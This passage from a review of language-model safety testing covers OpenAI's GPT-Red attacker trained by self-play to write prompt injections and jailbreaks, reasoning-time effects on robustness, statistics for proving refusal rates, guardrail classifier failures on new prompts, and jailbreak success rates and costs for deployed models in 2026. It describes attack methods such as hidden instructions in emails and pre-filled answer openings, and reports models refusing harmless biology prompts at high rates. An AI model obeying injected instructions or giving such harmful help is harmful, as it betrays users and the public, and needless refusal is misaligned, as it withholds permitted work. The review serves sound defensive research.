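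They also acknowledge that adding a direction explores only activity close to what the model already produces, and that some real jailbreaks may move the activity further away.

### GPT-Red, an attacker trained on a large scale

OpenAI instead used much more computing to search for attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained, starting from GPT-5.5, to attack other models. The training used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest published safety training run. OpenAI did this because good attack data is scarce. Collections from human testers are small, and models quickly learn the particular patterns in them without becoming robust to new ones.

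GPT-Red mostly learned prompt injection, a different problem from jailbreaking, where the user wants something harmful. In a typical prompt injection, the user asks for something ordinary, and an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working on the task. The model should ignore those instructions and finish what the user asked for.

This difference makes training environments easy to build. OpenAI already had a large supply of ordinary tasks for training its models, such as searching the web, reading emails and writing code. It converted them by letting the attacker edit one piece of outside material. Each round of training then goes as follows:

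1. The system picks a task, a defending model, a place for the attack and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules.
4. The defender carries on with the task after reading the attack.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the task.
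6. Both models update.

The defender can't win by refusing everything, because it also has to finish the task.

Wallace and colleagues call the method self-play, since attacker and defender improve together. In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders trained this way became robust faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against a fixed attacker. The attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist one approach and recovered when the attacker found another. Attacks were more varied with several defenders, because the attacker learned to look for each one's particular weaknesses. With a single defender, it often settled on a narrow range of attacks.

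OpenAI then included GPT-Red's prompt injections in the training of GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, new datasets and coding tasks, all left out of training | GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| New attacks in scenarios from a 2025 competition | GPT-Red | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Original attacks from that competition | People | None succeeded |
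| Hardest category of attacks in chat messages | GPT-Red | Resisted 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

For the first test, OpenAI split some of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. It also kept coding tasks out of training. The gains therefore extended to stronger attacks and kinds of task the model hadn't seen in training.

The human attacks are the best evidence that the robustness extends beyond GPT-Red, but people wrote them in 2025 and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks, but it also generated the ones used in training. Neither test used a new attacker that had time to study the finished model. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 also differ in many ways besides this training, so the jump from 5.2% to 95.9% doesn't measure GPT-Red's effect alone.

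Jailbreaks were a smaller part of GPT-Red's training. The attacker tried to steer conversations towards harmful help, and a grading scheme scored how close the answer came to the most harmful one possible. One filter rejected attacks that already contained the harmful material and only asked for it in another form, and a second rejected conversations that no real user would have. Scoring jailbreaks is harder to automate than scoring prompt injections, where a program can often check directly whether the defender leaked a password. The gains in the table are all for prompt injection, and Wallace and colleagues say they plan more training on jailbreaks.

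### Whether longer reasoning can replace training data

Developers can also use more computing power when the model answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which may help them detect a disguised harmful request. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by letting OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, with no adversarial training for the tasks in question. As reasoning time increased, many attacks succeeded less often, in some cases almost never, but there were important exceptions.

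Later results are mixed. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that more reasoning makes models less robust when attackers can access it, because each extra step gives them more to exploit. In tests of one attack in *Safety Paradox* (2026), high reasoning effort cut the attack's success rate to zero on GPT-OSS-120B, but more than 1,600 tokens of reasoning lowered it only from 98.8% to 76.3% on Gemma 4 26B.

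*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that such differences arise because reasoning helps more when an attack is made of parts that resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, extra reasoning helped most in models that were already fairly robust, and differences in model size didn't explain the pattern. A model can use the extra steps to apply what it learned from training on attacks, but without that training it may have nothing relevant to apply. If the hypothesis is right, reasoning makes attack data more useful rather than replacing it.

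According to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), it is unclear whether longer thinking lets a model weigh a harmful request properly or whether an attack steers the decision near the start. If the attack steers it early, most of the extra thinking would come too late to change whether the model refuses.

Adversarial training also uses computing only once per model, while reasoning uses it on every request, and most requests are harmless. Adding 1,000 word pieces of reasoning to each of a million requests means generating a billion more word pieces. If a model already reasons at length, the protection takes no extra computing. Otherwise, the comparison depends on how many attack examples a given amount of reasoning could replace, which none of these papers reports.

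## How many attacks it takes to show that refusal holds

After training a model by any of these methods, a developer still has to test whether it refuses reliably. The test attacks are only a sample of what attackers might send, so their number and variety limit what the developer can conclude. One harmful answer is enough to prove that refusal can fail, but if the model refuses thousands of attacks, the developer can only put an upper limit on how often it fails.

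### The rule of three

Call each harmful answer a break, and suppose that every attempt has the same chance $p$ of causing one, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no breaks in $n$ attempts is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n .$$

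If a model refuses in all of n independent attack attempts, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that its break rate is under about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A claim of under 1% takes about 300 attempts without a break, and a claim of under 0.1% takes about 3,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

One break in $n$ attempts raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$. A developer who finds one break in 3,000 attempts can therefore claim only that the break rate is under 0.16%. To restore the stronger claim after training on that break, the developer would need new attempts, because the original 3,000 include a prompt the model was trained on.

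When breaks are rare, errors by the judge matter more. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 causes a break and the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers. In 3,000 attempts it would report about 33 breaks, of which 30 would be false alarms. People can check 33 answers by hand, but finding the breaks the judge missed would mean reading the rest too. If the judge catches only 80% of breaks, showing that the break rate is under 0.1% takes 3,750 attempts with no reported breaks instead of 3,000.

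### Small rates and persistent attackers

An attacker who fails can try again. With $k$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one break is

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

In November 2026, jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4% of attempts, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 76%.

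To keep the chance of a break over 100 attempts below 5%, a model's chance of breaking on each attempt must be no more than about 0.05%. Showing this takes roughly 6,000 test attempts, all of which must fail. In general, showing that an attacker's overall chance of success is below 5% takes about 60 times as many failed test attempts as the attacker will make. For an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts, that is about 60,000.

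### Why real attempts aren't independent or random

The 76% could be far too high or too low for a particular attacker. Suppose that 1.4% of harmful requests always get an answer and the rest never do. An attacker who wants one particular answer has a 1.4% chance of getting it, even after sending the same request 100 times. An attacker who would accept any harmful answer and tries 100 different requests has a 76% chance of getting one.

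The same problem reduces the value of large test sets. If a tester rewords each of 300 requests ten ways, the result is 3,000 prompts but fewer than 3,000 independent attempts. A standard correction gives the effective number as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of rewordings per request and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. With $\rho=0.5$, the 3,000 prompts are worth about 545 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean test rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%. With $\rho=1$, they are worth only 300. The true correlation is probably somewhere in between, since close paraphrases can get different responses, as Anonto and colleagues found.

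Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 157,308 of the messages, or 2.8%, caused a break. Only 1,179 people caused any breaks, averaging 133 each. If everyone had sent an equal share of the messages, about 1,260, and each message had had a 2.8% chance of causing a break, practically everyone would have succeeded. Some of this unevenness must come from differences in effort, because people who gave up after ten messages would usually have found nothing. Gray Swan also counts every message as an attempt, including those that only prepare for a later one. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled and patient attacker could do.

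Such an attacker doesn't pick prompts at random either. If one prompt in 10,000 works, a test of 3,000 random prompts has a 74% chance of including none that work. Someone who finds a working prompt can share it. The rule of three therefore puts an upper bound on the average break rate for prompts like those in the test, not on the robust error.

Finally, the system can change between tests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biology test shift from day to day, and takes this as evidence that developers keep modifying the safeguards around the models. Pooling attempts from several weeks could therefore mix results from different systems.

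### What each kind of held-out test supports

To test refusal, a developer can hold back prompts, intents or whole attack families from training, or let people attack the finished model. If no attack succeeds, the result supports a different claim in each case.

| What the tester uses | What is new to the model | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | Wording | The model handles new variants of familiar attacks on familiar subjects |
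| Held-out intents | Harmful subject | Familiar disguises no longer work on similar new subjects |
| Held-out attack families | Kind of disguise | Refusal carries over to disguises like those held back |
| Attackers who adapt to the model | Anything they can find | Attackers with similar skill, time and access would probably fail |

The sample size in the rule of three should be the number of new items of the kind the claim is about. Suppose a model refuses 3,000 independent prompts from ten held-out attack families. The tester can claim a break rate under 0.1% for prompts from those ten families. For claims about other families, the sample size is ten, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of $1-0.05^{1/10}$, or 26%, on the share of similar families that contain attacks that work.

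Showing that fewer than 1% of attack families break the model would take about 300 held-out families, far more than the 17 mechanisms in the MLCommons taxonomy. A finer classification would supply more families, but many would be closely related. The families would also have to be a random sample of those attackers will use, which the Good–Turing estimate also requires.

When attackers adapt, the natural unit to count is the attacker or team. If 20 independent red teams each spend a week on a model and all fail, the upper bound on another such team's chance of success is 14%. Each observation is expensive, and teams that share methods provide less evidence than the same number of independent teams.

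Fixed prompts can't replace this kind of test. Liang and colleagues' small model resisted nearly all fixed attacks but gave harmful answers to most attacks by agents that adjusted to its replies. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared 30,090 single prompts with 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 15 closed models, and the models ranked differently on the two tests. A developer who chose a model by its single-prompt score could therefore pick one that does worse under multi-turn attacks.

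### A classifier that scored 91% and then 34%

Accuracy can be much lower on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen requests before they reach a chatbot. It used 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it classified only 33.8% of the new prompts correctly, compared with 91.0% of the public ones.

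Chance can't explain a gap of 57 percentage points. Young puts the margin of error for the new prompts at 8.2 points either way, so the true figure for similar prompts is probably between 26% and 42%. The different shares of harmless prompts in the two sets (about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts and ten of the 145 new ones) don't explain the gap either, because Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones.

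One possible cause is that the classifier's training data included the public prompts. The classifier might instead have learned their style, or the new prompts might have been harder. Young acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these explanations. Most of the public prompts stated their harmful purpose openly or used well-known jailbreaks, whereas many of the new ones placed a request in a plausible professional setting.

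The new set was also narrow. Requests framed as business or research made up 75 of its 145 prompts, and the ten classifiers together misclassified 96.8% of the business prompts and 76.6% of the research prompts. Young wrote the prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed. In one, a supposed vendor asks how to get access to a company's vendor database, as an honest vendor might. The people who labelled the prompts agreed closely with one another, but the text alone gives a classifier little basis for flagging the vendor's request.

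The result is therefore strong evidence that 91% on public prompts doesn't carry over to new ones, but only weak evidence that 34% is the right figure for attacks in general. Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how little their accuracy falls on new prompts. By that measure IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did best, falling from 56.2% to 49.7%. But it misclassified about a third of the harmless prompts, and random guessing would show no fall. Reporting accuracy separately for new harmful prompts and new harmless ones would be more useful than reporting the size of the fall.

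### Harmful answers that remain within reach

Testers often record one answer per prompt, usually the one the model produces by choosing the most likely word piece at every step. Repeating the test adds nothing, because the model gives essentially the same answer each time. The test also doesn't measure how likely a harmful answer is when the model samples its words at random, as chatbots generally do.

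*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (October 2026) measures that probability directly. For a prompt $x$, harmful reachability is the total probability of all harmful continuations $y$ that are $L$ word pieces long:

$$H_L(x)=\sum_{y\ \text{harmful}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Nobody can list all these continuations, since each step offers tens of thousands of choices. The method keeps at most the two most likely word pieces at each of eight steps, leaving at most 256 continuations. Another language model judges which of them are harmful, and the method adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones. It treats the discarded branches as unknown, so the total leaves out the probability of any harmful text in them.

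The researchers applied this to four open models and 100 harmful requests. They also wrapped the requests in 18 jailbreak templates and took the highest reachability any template produced.

| Model | Harmful likeliest answers, plain requests | Reachability, plain requests | Requests that any template broke | Highest reachability with templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
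| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

All four models score perfectly on plain requests by the usual measure, attack success rate, yet Mistral's reachability is about 100 times Llama's. At the other end of the scale, three of the models have an attack success rate of 100%, and reachability separates them too. The rate is that high partly because the researchers sampled 100 answers for each template, or 1,800 per request. If each of 1,800 independent answers had a 0.2% chance of being harmful, there would be a 97% chance that at least one was harmful.

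The researchers checked the measure against how often sampled answers were harmful, according to a different judge. Across 540 combinations of request and template, the rank correlation was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model. Picking the template with the highest reachability for each request made attacks succeed 2.6 to 7.4 times as often as picking one at random. A tester with a limited budget could use the measure to decide which attacks to try first.

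They also used it to guide an automated search for jailbreaks, and compared this search with one guided by a judge's ratings of the model's answers. Against Llama, the judge-guided search succeeded in 57% of runs, and at least one of the two succeeded in 78%. Running any search twice would probably produce some of that increase. But on all four models tested, each search found jailbreaks that the other had missed, so one attack program's failure is limited evidence that another would fail.

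The measure covers only the first eight word pieces of an answer, where Qi and colleagues found that refusal training has most of its effect. A model that began with a warning and then gave harmful details might therefore score well. The measure also needs the probabilities of individual word pieces, which many commercial services don't provide, so outsiders often can't apply it to closed models.

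### Current figures for deployed models

In November, Gray Swan tested models with single-turn and multi-turn attacks seeking help with chemical and biological misuse. A single attempt succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time for chemical requests and 2.9% for biological requests. The rates were 2.3% and 3.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan also ran a contest that month with a different mix of models and attacks, where the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

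These rates don't count needless refusals, which can be common. *RefusalBench* found this with biology prompts. Nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless ones ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. The benchmark subtracts the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the rate on dangerous ones, which gives Grok at least 92 points and Kimi at most 9.

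Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a similar combined score, the Safety Index, on December 1. The index is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless requests about the same kinds of harm, with more weight on refusals. It draws on four public tests and a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias and privacy, where the right response depends more on judgement or context. A high score therefore doesn't mean a model handles borderline requests well.

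The clearest failure comes from *Security Stress Test*, by Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. In May, they tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It blocked every direct request, but three kinds of attack succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain. One was a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model, which worked unchanged. Another supplied the opening of the model's answer, exploiting the weakness that recovery examples address. A few disguised requests would have been enough to reveal both problems, which no number of direct requests would have done.

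FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead measures the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. This measure is suited to attackers who reuse jailbreaks, because they pay for the search only once. In July, finding one that worked in every domain cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI used several hundred thousand prompts across the four models and found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI calls the results a floor because it tested a representative set of attacks and a skilled attacker could find more.

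Comparing any of these figures with the training experiments requires knowing whether the tester attacked the model alone or a whole system with filters.

| Test | What the tester attacked | Surrounding filters |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, November 2026 | Each model's "safeguards" | The rates don't separate filters from training |
| Artificial Analysis, closed models | The developer's own service | Any that the developer runs there |
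| Artificial Analysis, open-weight models | A copy run locally | None |
| Struppek and colleagues | DeepSeek's official service | Any that DeepSeek runs there |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | Deployed models | Included, along with monitors |

A filter can hide large differences in training. If a model gives a harmful answer to 20% of attacks and a filter stops 95% of those answers, 1% of attacks succeed. The same share succeed if another model gives harmful answers to only 2% of attacks and its filter stops half of them. The two systems look equally safe, although the first model gives harmful answers ten times as often before filtering. For the same reason, Artificial Analysis' scores can make closed models look better trained than open ones when part of the difference comes from filters.

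DeepSeek's result is easier to interpret, because the attacks got past both the model's training and any filters that DeepSeek was running. Either could have contributed to the model's perfect record on direct requests. For an open-weight model, anyone can check how much is due to training by running the weights without filters, as Artificial Analysis does. With a closed model, outsiders usually depend on the developer to switch the filters off or publish separate results. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.
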